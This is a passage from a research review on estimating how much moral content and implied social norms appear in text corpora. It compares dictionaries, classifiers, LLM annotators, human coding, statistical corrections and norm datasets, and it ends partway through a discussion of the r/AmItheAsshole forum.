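| Twitter | Twitter | Fairness | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Reddit | Twitter | Fairness | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Reddit | Twitter | Purity | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Twitter | Reddit | Care | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Twitter | Reddit | Authority | 0.23 | 0.44 | 1.91 |

The classifier's count of fairness would be almost exactly right on text like its training data. On text from the other site, the counts range from less than a third to almost twice the true amount, and without new labels nobody could tell whether a given count was too low or too high.

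*Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) found smaller losses. F1 pooled across all labels fell by 14.9% from Twitter to Reddit and by only 1.5% in the other direction. But the labels included "non-moral", the most common one in both corpora, so good results on non-moral texts may have hidden losses on the rarer foundations.

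Web pages differ from tweets much more than Reddit comments do. Mformer's training texts average 27 tokens, and MoralBERT processes at most 150 tokens at a time, while a page in C4 averages about 430. Researchers would have to cut pages into passages before classifying them, and many passages would be product descriptions or instructions, which are rare in the classifiers' training data.

In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) compared their classifier, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with Mformer on nine collections, and theirs had the higher AUC on eight. They then used it to study tweets about COVID-19 and checked it against 100 of those tweets labeled by three people. Its AUC was 0.84, but its average precision, which summarizes precision across all possible cut-offs, was only 0.56. Average precision is lower when a label is rare, while AUC is not, so a classifier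 with a good AUC can still produce many false flags.

### Asking a large language model

A researcher can also ask a large language model which moral foundations a text expresses, without training a classifier. Skórski and Landowska compared this with fine-tuning a small model, DeBERTa. The table shows their results for detecting whether a text has any moral content, which is the question that matters most here.

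| Method | Tweets: precision | Tweets: recall | Reddit: precision | Reddit: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the same corpus | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the other corpus | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini, prompted | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Skórski and Landowska conclude that fine-tuning is still better. But Claude Sonnet 4 and the DeBERTa model trained on tweets both had an F1 of 0.78 at detecting whether Reddit comments had moral content. This comparison is more relevant to a pretraining corpus, which has no labelled examples of its own to begin with. The language models did much worse at naming individual moral foundations, especially loyalty and sanctity, where they missed between 53% and 90% of the Reddit cases.

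The same two researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Human Judgment*. On average, language models missed 19.4% of the cases of each foundation, while human coders missed 52.7%, but the models had a higher false-alarm rate (16.1% against 10.1%). Claude Sonnet 4 appears in both studies, and its results on the Reddit corpus differ strikingly between them.

| Foundation | Share of cases missed, if one coder's label is enough | Share of cases missed, if a statistical model infers the labels |
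|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% |

Slightly different prompts may account for some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the labels that the researchers treated as correct. Under the first rule, a foundation that only one of four coders noticed counts as present, and a language model that ignores it has made an error. For the second study they estimated how reliable each coder was and inferred the most probable label. If π is how common a label is, the probability that a text truly has it is proportional to

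π × θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θⱼ,

where each θ is the probability that a particular coder would respond as they did to a text with that label.

Suppose 20% of texts concern loyalty, and each coder notices half of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If one of three coders flags a text, the score for "loyalty" is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the score for "not loyalty" is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.036. The text has a 41% chance of being about loyalty, so the inferred label is "no".

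*Beyond Human Judgment* also treats the language model under test as an additional coder, so the model's answer helps determine the label it is scored against. If the method estimates that the model detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 15% of the rest, a "yes" from the model raises the probability in this example from 41% to 81%. The inferred label changes to "yes", and the model's answer counts as correct. With only three or four human coders per text, this could considerably overstate the language models' accuracy.

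The language models' advantage over human coders also shrinks or disappears on the broader question of whether a text is moral. *Beyond Human Judgment* measures this with balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. On Reddit comments, the average coder scored 75%, Claude Sonnet 4 74%, DeepSeek-V3 68% and Llama 4 Maverick 62%. On tweets, the average coder scored 72% and the language models scored between 68% and 77%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

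One of the human "misses" in *Beyond Human Judgment* is a Reddit comment that calls a therapist's breach of confidence immoral. The paper reports that no coder detected moral language in it, but the coders may have chosen the label for thin moral language, which an analysis limited to five foundations discards.

Language models can also distort a count of values by confusing one value with another. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The models picked the intended value 68% of the time. For universalism, concern for all people and nature, precision was 0.83 but recall was only 0.48. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the counted share to the true share, here 0.57, and universalism made up only 5.8% of the models'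 answers instead of 10%. In 30% of the universalism texts, the models chose benevolence, which is concern for people close to oneself. A count based on these answers would overstate the texts' concern for friends and family and understate their concern for humanity.

However, the test was a forced choice and every text expressed some value, so it doesn't show whether the models would find values in text that has none. The construction of the test set suggests they might. Chetvergov and colleagues first had one model assign a value to each candidate text, then asked GPT-4.1-mini, which could also answer "none". It did so for 12% to 31% of the texts, depending on the value.

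### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Terms such as recall and false alarm only make sense if each text has a correct label, but coders often disagree about whether a text is moral. Judging by the agreement scores in *Beyond Human Judgment*, they gave the same answer about 67% of the time for the tweets and 69% for the Reddit comments.

Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but some may reflect different moral views. If a man skips his sister's wedding to go fishing, one coder may see a betrayal of family and another a private decision. Trager and colleagues told their coders to aim for consistency without suppressing their own beliefs. They then chose the five coders who would label most of the comments partly by how well each agreed with other coders, which probably removed some of the variety they wanted to keep.

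Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, tested whether the disagreements in the Twitter corpus follow a pattern. They added a component to a BERT classifier that adjusts its prediction for each of the 23 coders. This raised the average F1 for predicting individual labels from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100, whereas knowing who the coder was would not help if the disagreements were random slips. The improvement was largest for authority and purity and smallest for fairness.

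This shows that coders differ consistently, but the differences may not be moral. A simpler version of the model, with just three numbers per coder, reached 66.8. When Ren and colleagues replaced those numbers with each coder's overall tendency to use a label, performance was about the same, so much of that smaller gain seems to come from some people flagging more than others. Some groups of coders also labeled few or no tweets in common, so the larger model may have learned differences in topic as well as outlook. The researchers could not settle this because they had no information on the coders' politics or values.

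The rule for combining coders' labels greatly affects the count. Coders found care or harm in 20.4% of their individual readings of tweets, but if one such reading is enough to label a tweet, 40.6% of the tweets concern care or harm. For purity, the figures are 9.3% and 22.3%.

The most defensible approach is to treat the share of text that an average coder would call moral and the share that most coders would call moral as answers to different questions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares human and machine judgments of ethical scenarios, uses the majority label as a practical reference point and explicitly not as moral truth. It also records the different reasons that coders gave. A count of moral text could similarly report both shares and how much they vary from coder to coder.

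### What happens when moral text is rare

Suppose 4% of the passages in a web corpus have moral content, close to the rate in recorded speech. A classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 correctly flags 3.2% of all passages and wrongly flags another 4.8%. In total it flags 8%, twice the true share, and 60% of its flags are wrong.

A specificity of 0.95 is optimistic for current tools. In Skórski and Landowska's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 33% of the non-moral tweets and 37% of the non-moral Reddit comments as moral. Its precision was still high because most of the test texts were moral. The last row of the table applies its Reddit error rates to a corpus in which moral passages are rare.

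| Texts | Moral share | Precision of Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 79% | 91% |
| Reddit comments | 57% | 75% |
| Hypothetical web corpus | 4% | 8.5% |

In the hypothetical corpus, the classifier would flag 39% of passages. The real result would probably be less extreme. A patent or a recipe should be easier to recognize as non-moral than a comment about the French election, and some of the "wrong" flags on Reddit must have been for thin moral language, which the researchers counted as non-moral. The rate of false flags on web text matters most, but nobody knows how much lower it would be than on Reddit.

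### Correcting the flagged share

If the error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect. The earlier formula for the share *m* that a dictionary flags holds for a classifier too. With true share *p*, recall *r* and specificity *s*, it is

*m* = *rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*m* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04, which matches the true 4%.

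The correction works only if the error rates are accurate for the corpus being measured. The table shows how small changes in the assumed error rates affect the corrected estimate when the classifier flags 8% of passages.

| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Estimated moral share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.91 | −1.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 6.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 4.6% |
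| 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.5% |

An error of two percentage points in specificity changes the estimate from 4% to 1.4% or 6.5%, and an error of four points can make it negative. An error of ten points in recall changes the estimate much less, because 96% of the passages have no moral content, and a small change in how often the classifier flags those passages adds or removes many flags.

Using the error rates from a published test is therefore not good enough. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false flags differed by four points between tweets and Reddit comments, which are fairly similar. The difference between Reddit comments and a web crawl could easily be several times larger.

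### Labelling a sample of the corpus itself

The remedy is to measure the classifier's errors on the pretraining corpus it will be used on. Statisticians call a general version of this idea prediction-powered inference.

1. Choose the length of a passage, the definition of moral content and the rule for combining coders' answers.
2. Draw 200,000 passages at random from the finished corpus, after all filtering and deduplication.
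3. Run the classifier on every passage and record the flagged share.
4. Pick 2,000 of those passages at random and have people code them without seeing the classifier's answers.
5. Work out the classifier's average error on the 2,000 passages and use it to correct the flagged share.

Let *F* be the flagged share among all 200,000 passages. For each of the *n* hand-coded passages, let *y* be 1 if people call it moral and *f* be 1 if the classifier flags it, and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

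*p* = *F* + (sum of all *y* − *f*) / *n*.

With the error rates from the example, the 2,000 passages would contain about 80 moral ones. The classifier would flag 64 of them, miss 16, and wrongly flag 96 others. The correction is (16 − 96) / 2,000, or −4 percentage points, which lowers the estimated moral share from 8% to 4%. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method requires no assumptions about recall or specificity. If coders disagree about a passage, *y* can be a fraction, such as two thirds, and the result is then the share of passages that an average coder would call moral.

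The 2,000 hand-coded passages also give an estimate of 4% without any help from the classifier (80 out of 2,000). The only reason to include the classifier is to make the estimate more precise, and a mediocre one can have the opposite effect. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of *f* / 200,000 + variance of (*y* − *f*) / 2,000).

In the example, the variance of *y* − *f* is 0.054, compared with 0.038 for *y* alone, because the classifier's many false flags add more noise than its correct flags remove.

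There are two ways to improve on this. The first is to give the classifier only as much weight as its accuracy justifies. The analyst starts with the share of moral passages in the hand-coded sample and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the flagged share in the full set and the flagged share in the sample. If the classifier flags 9% of the hand-coded passages but 8% of the full set, the sample probably contains slightly too much moral text, so the estimate should come down. The best λ in this example is about 0.39, which would lower the estimate by about 0.39 percentage points.

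The second is to use the classifier to decide which passages people should read. Flagged passages are 8% of the total, but they contain most of the moral text and account for most of the uncertainty. Coders could read about 630 flagged passages and 1,370 unflagged ones, and the analyst would weight the two groups by their true sizes.

| Method, with 2,000 hand-coded passages | 95% interval around 4% |
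|---|---|
| Hand-coded sample alone | 3.1% to 4.9% |
| Simple correction of the flagged share | 3.0% to 5.0% |
| Adjustment with the best λ | 3.3% to 4.7% |
| Extra coding of flagged passages | 3.5% to 4.5% |

With the last method, 2,000 passages give about as precise an estimate as 5,000 randomly chosen passages read by coders. A better classifier would help more. If its specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.95, the adjustment with λ would also give an interval of about 3.5% to 4.5%.

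These intervals cover only random sampling error. They don't include the effect of choosing different coders or a different definition, which could easily be larger. They also assume that people do the coding. If a second language model supplies the 2,000 labels, the result estimates how much text that model would label moral, and its consistent mistakes will remain.

### The missing count

No one appears to have published a count of the moral content of Common Crawl, C4, FineWeb, Dolma or the Pile, by dictionary or by classifier. Trager and colleagues list studies that have used their Reddit corpus, including work on political texts, news and song lyrics, but none on pretraining data.

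Cost does not explain the gap. Wettig and colleagues sorted 200 billion tokens of pages by topic with a classifier about as large as one of MoralBERT's. Classifying only a sample would cost far less. Skórski and Landowska list a price of $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. At that price, processing 200,000 passages would cost about $180, assuming 300 tokens per passage, including the instructions. Paying the coders for the 2,000 passages would probably cost more.

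## Norms that a text implies without stating

Word lists and most classifiers detect stated judgments. But people rarely write down a standard that everyone around them accepts, and often reveal it only by how they react when someone breaks it. To count such norms, researchers have to infer them from the text. Several teams have built methods for this that could in principle run on a web corpus, but the number of norms they find depends heavily on how thoroughly the annotator is told to search.

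### Why people leave out the obvious

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term reporting bias for the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". A program that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would rank murder as more common than hugging.

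The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers should give as much information as their listeners need and no more, which partly explains why writers leave things out. They rarely mention that people breathe, for example, because readers already know it. People also write more about what they care about, so a report on a forest fire gives the number of houses lost but probably not the number of chipmunks killed.

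Explicit moral statements probably over-represent disputed norms. Hardly anyone writes "I walked through the station and didn't hit anybody", and adults rarely need to tell each other that hitting strangers is wrong, but they argue at length about tipping and about who should pay for a wedding. A norm that few people state may therefore be one that nearly everyone accepts.

However, reporting bias also makes some norms easier to find, because people write about breaches. When someone commits murder or arrives late, the complaints, excuses and punishments that follow show what people expected. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that reveal unstated facts, and similar sentences can reveal norms.

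| Kind of sentence | Reveals a fact | Reveals a norm (invented examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "Both my legs hurt." | "Sorry I forgot your birthday." |
| Disappointed expectation | "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." | "He dented my car and didn't even leave a note." |
| Implicit denial | "The tree had no branches." | "The landlord never gave us a receipt." |

Apologies, complaints and reviews are full of sentences that imply a norm without stating it. Stories imply norms through consequences, as when a character who cheats loses his friends, and instructions imply them through requests, as when a hostel asks guests to whisper after ten. But a reviewer's fury that a café admits children is evidence of one customer's expectation, which most people may not share. And if nobody breaks or mentions a norm, there is no reaction from which to infer it.

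### What one anecdote implies

Consider a short invented story:

"Dan borrowed Priya's car for the weekend. On Monday he left the keys on her desk while she was at lunch, and that evening she found an empty tank and a long scrape on the door. When he asked for the car again on Friday, she told him it was at the garage."

The story contains no words of praise or blame, but a reader could infer at least six norms from it:

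- People should ask before using someone else's car.
- A borrower should replace the fuel.
- Someone who damages a borrowed thing should own up to it.
- That person should also offer to pay for the repair.
- Someone who has abused a favour should not ask for it again so soon.
- A small lie can be an acceptable way to refuse.

Some of these norms are more clearly implied than others. Priya's excuse suggests that she is annoyed, but doesn't show whether the fuel, the scrape or the silence bothered her most. Readers may also disagree about the lie. And the first four could be combined into one norm, "treat other people's things with care", so even readers who understand the story the same way could count different numbers of norms.

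### Social Chemistry 101

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) made the largest early attempt to write down norms that texts imply without stating, in *Social Chemistry 101*. They collected 104,000 one-sentence situations: 32,000 post titles from Reddit's r/confessions, 30,000 from r/AmItheAsshole, 30,000 sentences from a collection of everyday stories and 12,000 headlines from the advice column Dear Abby.

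Paid workers read each situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind. Each rule had to combine a judgment with an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", and make sense without the situation. Rules could not be too vague ("It's rude to be cheap") or too specific ("Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude"). For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the paper gives four rules: injuring people is unacceptable, people should not steal, betraying a friend is bad, and wanting revenge is OK.

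The workers wrote 292,000 rules, about 2.8 per situation, and 260,000 of the rules were unique. They then labelled the rules on 12 dimensions. Some of these dimensions identify whom a rule applies to and whether that person is actually doing the action being judged. The table shows most of the others.

| Attribute | What the worker decided | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Category | What kind of rule it is | Morality, social norm, advice or "it is what it is" |
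| Moral foundations | Which concerns it involves | Any of the five, or none |
| Social judgment | How good or bad the rule makes the action | Five levels |
| Anticipated agreement | What share of people would agree | Five bands |
| Cultural pressure | How strongly people around the worker encourage or discourage the action | Five levels |
| Legality | Whether the action is legal where the worker lives | Legal, illegal or tolerated |
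| Agency | Whether people do it or it happens to them | Two |

There are 365,000 sets of these labels, so most rules have only one set. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reports that 50 workers supplied labels for 400 rules, 100 from each source.

The category label matters for counting norms because some of the rules of thumb are not norms. For example, "It is nice to be tall" is in the category "it is what it is", but a count that treated every rule of thumb as a norm would include it.

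The anticipated-agreement label is relevant to reporting bias because it lets a researcher separate norms that nearly everyone accepts from disputed ones without relying on how often people state them. But the label is a worker's guess about how many other people would agree, and the dataset is limited to the norms of English-speaking North America.

Forbes and colleagues also trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write rules and labels, and ran it on 50,000 political headlines. The model wrote more rules about care and fairness for headlines from left-leaning sources, and more about loyalty and sanctity for those from right-leaning sources. The correlations were tiny, at most 0.05 in absolute value for any moral foundation. Because the model wrote a rule for every headline, the results can compare the kinds of norms that headlines suggest but cannot show how many headlines imply a norm.

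### Norms that depend on place and role

"It's okay to drink coffee" is true of a customer in a café but not of a barista who is serving. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) recorded such conditions in *NormBank*. They chose 129 settings, such as buses and restaurants, and had GPT-3 suggest roles and behaviours for each. Annotators in the United States then described circumstances in which a behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. In a dentist's office, for example, spitting is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is checking in.

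NormBank contains 155,000 norms across 70,000 situations, with an average of 2.6 conditions per norm. These conditions can interact. For example, a waiter may drink soda, and people may generally drink soda while working, but a waiter may not drink soda while working. A count that recorded only "drinking soda is okay" would miss that restriction.

By majority vote, outside judges rated only 55% of a sample of the human-written situations correct, compared with 61% of those written by a version of GPT-3. However, Ziems and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to write about more conventional cases. The researchers attribute disagreements to differences in background. For example, one annotator knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year and marked this as normal, while another marked it as unexpected.

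NormBank starts from behaviours, not from passages of text, so it doesn't show how often any norm appears in a corpus. It could serve as a checklist, but "expected" in NormBank also covers things that people merely tend to do, so a count based on it would mix habits with obligations.

### Values, rights and duties written by a model

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties that bore on each of 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi, an AI system that gives moral verdicts. GPT-4 also labelled whether each value, right or duty supported the action, opposed it or could do either.

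| | Total | Distinct | Average per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 3.15 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 1.58 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 2.31 |

People then checked a tenth of the results. All three annotators approved 91% of the items, and they suggested a missing item 0.35% of the time. In a separate study, 613 Americans from varied backgrounds said whether they agreed with items for 100 situations, and their answers did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

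These checks show that people find GPT-4's lists reasonable, but not that they would have thought of the items themselves. Sorensen and colleagues trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on the lists and had it score how relevant each item was to its situation. The correlation between these scores and the share of 18 people who called each item relevant was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the model's size. A cut-off on Kaleido's score would therefore be a poor substitute for asking people which norms a text brings to mind.

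### A procedure that could run on a corpus

In *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, which develops Claude, extracted values from users' conversations with Claude rather than from a pretraining corpus. The study started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A model removed those that called mainly for facts, which left 308,210 (44%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in each remaining conversation, naming each value in one to four words, or answered "none".

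Claude listed the values that the assistant stated or showed through its choices. For users, Claude listed only the values they stated, because the researchers did not want to infer private matters.

| | Assistant | Users |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Stated or implied values | Stated values only |
| Distinct values | 3,307 | 2,483 |
| Average per conversation | 4.0 | 1.48 |
| Conversations with none | 1.4% | 54.9% |

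The percentages apply only to conversations that passed the filter. If the others contained no values, 43% of all 700,000 conversations would have an assistant value and 20% a user value.

Researchers could adapt this procedure to a web corpus:

1. Draw passages at random from the finished corpus, without first removing the factual ones.
2. Ask a model to list the norms or values that each passage states, with "none" as an allowed answer.
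3. Ask separately for those that the passage implies.
4. Group labels that mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues grouped the 3,307 assistant values into 266 clusters, then 26, then five.
5. Report the share of passages with at least one norm, separately for stated and implied norms.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a norm. The assistant's most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the filtered conversations) and professionalism (22.9%), followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. These are standards of good work, and only some of them are moral in the usual sense.

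It would also be difficult to tell whose values a text expresses. Huang and colleagues note that when Claude writes a prayer for a user, it is debatable whether religious devotion is Claude's value. The same problem arises in web text when a novelist writes a villain's speech. Like reports of what others believe, this problem matters mainly for a study of which values the corpus endorses.

Six reviewers checked the model's lists of values for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They considered which values they would have named, then decided whether the model's list covered them without reading too much into the text. They accepted 98.8% of the lists of assistant values and 93.8% of the lists of user values. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. The high approval rate is also weak evidence of how well the model would do on web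 pages where the right answer is "none", which may make up most of a corpus.

### The number depends on the instructions

A determined reader can find a norm in almost any text. A bus timetable implies that buses should be punctual, and a recipe implies that food should be safe to eat. In Social Chemistry 101, the story sentence "They weren't sure either so he started asking friends" led to five rules, including "It's okay to ask your friends about something you need to know." Workers had to write at least one rule for each situation unless they marked it as unclear, sexual, disturbing or controversial, so the dataset cannot show how many ordinary sentences imply no norm.

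The number of norms per text in these projects follows the instructions or settings quite closely.

| Annotator and text | Instruction or setting | Average per text |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers, one-sentence situations | Write one to five | 2.8 |
| GPT-4, short situations | List relevant values, rights and duties | 7.0 |
| Kaleido, short situations | "Concise" setting | 5.0 |
| Kaleido, short situations | "Verbose" setting | 11.1 |
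| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole conversations | List the assistant's values, or "none" | 4.0 |

Claude listed more items for a whole conversation than the paid workers wrote for a single sentence, but fewer than GPT-4 or Kaleido listed for a short situation. Dividing these counts by text length would make short texts look far denser in norms than long ones, mainly because people and models list a few items for every text, whatever its length.

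*Values in the Wild* gives an example of how a prompt's wording changes the values a model identifies. In the example, a user asks an assistant to shorten the product title of an artificial mousse cake. The model lists helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence when prompted for stated or implied values, but returns "none" when prompted only for stated values.

The study's totals vary in the same way. The share of conversations with user values was 45.1% under the prompt for stated values and 64.3% under a prompt that asked how the assistant responded to values the user "expresses or strongly implies". A small change in wording thus raised the share by 19 points.

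Having people approve the results does not determine where to set the threshold. In Sorensen and colleagues' tests, judges rated Kaleido's verbose lists more accurate than GPT-4's in 69% of comparisons, but its concise lists in only 32%. If people tend to prefer longer lists, a researcher who tunes a system to their preferences will get a higher count.

Models can also miss moral content. Skórski and Landowska found that language models identified many moral foundations only when explicitly told to look harder. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which covers texts that use moral values to support a demand, 43 of the 51 demands that models overlooked were implicit. That suggests implicit demands are harder to detect, though the figure also depends on what share of all demands were implicit.

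Human coders also have to decide how much to infer from a text. Under the guidelines for the Twitter corpus, quoted in *Beyond Human Judgment*, coders should use weak signals but not speculate about what the author meant. The boundary between the two is not obvious, and where coders draw it affects how much moral content they count.

### The annotator's own leanings

The choice of annotator affects both which norms are found and how many. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) used the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States. People who had lived in each country wrote the norms that its films brought to mind, and GPT-4o did the same. Other people from those countries then rated these norms.

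GPT-4o's norms scored about as well as the human ones on accuracy, though slightly lower for China, but they were less specific to the culture. Telling the model to answer as someone from the country made no significant difference. A corpus count based on GPT-4o could therefore make Iranian and American texts look more alike than they are, even if its norms scored well on accuracy.

Huang and colleagues raise a related concern about using Claude to analyse its own conversations. A model trained to be helpful may be biased towards finding helpfulness, although it may also be better at identifying what shaped the assistant's replies. On web text, the same bias could lead it to overcount values such as "clarity" in instructional writing like repair manuals.

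### Controls that would help

Researchers could measure how often a model finds norms that aren't there by mixing in passages that people agree imply none, such as parts lists and rainfall tables. Suppose the model flags a norm in 60% of web passages and 50% of neutral ones, and catches 90% of the passages that people call norm-laden. The Rogan–Gladen correction then estimates that (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 25%, of the web passages imply a norm. The neutral passages have to resemble the ordinary parts of the corpus, because the model may be much less likely to flag a rainfall table than a neutral passage from a travel blog.

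Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido on ten clearly bad and ten clearly good situations that they wrote, and it never generated a reason for the bad ones or against the good ones. This is some evidence that Kaleido doesn't produce false balance, but none of the 20 situations was morally neutral, so the test doesn't show how it handles neutral ones.

Swapping norms between passages would show which ones are generic. "People should be considerate" fits nearly any text, so finding it on a particular page is little evidence about that page's content. Forbes and colleagues ran a version of this test when they paired situations with random rules from their dataset. People rated the relevance of the random rules at about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 3, and that of the best model's rules at about 2.8. A norm that scores as well on a random page as on the page it came from should not add to the count.

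Human coders should write down the norms they find in a passage before seeing the model's list. In *VideoNorms* (2025), a model proposes norms for clips from American and Chinese television shows, and three trained annotators with relevant cultural backgrounds correct them. This is a good way to build a dataset, but the proposals may lead annotators to accept norms they would not have thought of themselves. Lists written without the model's proposals would give an independent estimate of how many passages imply any norm.

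Agreement between models from different developers would also help, if they all used the same definition. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) found that six models differed significantly from one another in the values implied by their choices on 27 of 30 tasks, such as dividing students into study groups. The models were not labelling text, but models whose choices differ this much may well identify different norms in it. Even so, agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on similar web text can miss the same norms.

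A stricter definition could also require the annotator to point to something in the passage that reveals the norm, such as a complaint, an apology or a punishment. That would exclude the bus timetable. It would keep the story of Dan and Priya, because Priya makes an excuse, but exclude the story of the woman who took the bus back to return forty dollars, because nobody in it reacts to what she did.

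## Forums where people judge one another's conduct

On judgment forums, readers say outright who was in the wrong, and usually why, whereas most stories leave readers to work out which norm someone broke. The best-known such forum, Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, has 24 million members, according to the magazine Nautilus. Few parts of the web are likely to contain more moral judgment per page. The forum also has clear boundaries, so its share of a training corpus is much easier to estimate than the share of moral text in general.

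### From post to verdict

On the forum studied in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022), a member describes a recent, non-violent conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong. The post's title must begin with "AITA" ("Am I the asshole?") or, for something the poster is only considering, "WIBTA" ("Would I be the asshole?"). Other members reply and can give their verdict with one of five codes.

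| Code | Stands for | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party |
| YTA | You're the asshole | The poster |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Both |
| NAH | No assholes here | Neither |
| INFO | More information needed | Undecided |

Members also vote comments up or down. After 18 hours, a program labels the post with the verdict from the highest-scoring comment. That verdict may not be the most common one. If 60 of 100 commenters write NTA but the verdict in the highest-scoring comment is YTA, the label will be YTA.

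*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) reprints a typical short post. The poster's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, was too embarrassed to buy a morning-after pill and asked the poster to get it for her. The poster refused, thinking she needed to learn to talk to people. The top commenter answered YTA ("you're the asshole"), arguing that she could learn that when she wants a coffee, but not when her whole future may be at stake.

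A reader who saw only the post would have to guess which norm, if any, the poster had broken. The comment gives a verdict and a reason, so the whole thread resembles a worked example. Counting moral words could still miss much of this moral content, since a dictionary of moral terms is unlikely to contain "YTA".

### How advice differs from a verdict

Advice columns also pair a problem with a response, but readers see only one columnist's opinion and can't tell how many people share it. The Danish radio programme *Sara og Monopolet* is a little closer to the forum, because a panel of usually three guests discusses each listener's dilemma. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes. One dilemma is from a woman who keeps finding out that her partner has been seeing his ex-girlfriend without telling her.

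The panel can answer that without deciding whether the partner has done anything wrong. On average, it recommends 6.7 courses of action per dilemma and advises against 1.4. Kostiuk and colleagues add that guests may avoid controversial opinions on air. The programme is also mainly audio, so little of it has probably reached a text corpus.

Advice forums on Reddit differ from r/AmItheAsshole in a similar way. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 5,728 dilemmas from four such forums, covering careers, friendship, advice from men, and advice from women. Each dilemma is a choice between two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town, and GPT-4o named the main value behind each option (here, fulfilment and stability). In the careers forum, security often conflicted with personal growth. Such posts show what people want from life, but many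 contain little about what people owe one another.

Users of relationship forums ask what to do, but a high share of the r/relationship_advice comments in the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus are labeled as moral, which suggests that replies often pass judgment as well.

### Which conflicts people bring

Nguyen and colleagues collected 148,691 posts and 18.5 million comments dated between June 2013 and April 2020. They removed posts about the forum itself, very short posts and posts with few comments, which left 108,307. They then used an algorithm to sort the pre-2020 posts into 70 groups of posts with similar vocabulary, named the groups and merged them into 47 topics.

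Communication and relationships were the most common topics, and family and friends were also frequent. Most posts combined at least two topics, such as family and money. To check the results, the researchers showed people newer posts, each with four possible topics. In 82% of answers, people chose at least one of the algorithm's top two topics.

In a larger study, *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of 29 types of dilemma, which took more than 1,300 hours of human coding. They then trained a classifier on 5,090 hand-labelled posts and used it to sort 369,161 posts by type. The table shows some of the types, which can overlap. The last column gives the average share of verdicts that blame the poster (YTA or ESH) in posts where the poster was the person who acted.

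| Type of dilemma | Share of posts | Verdicts blaming the poster |
|---|---|---|
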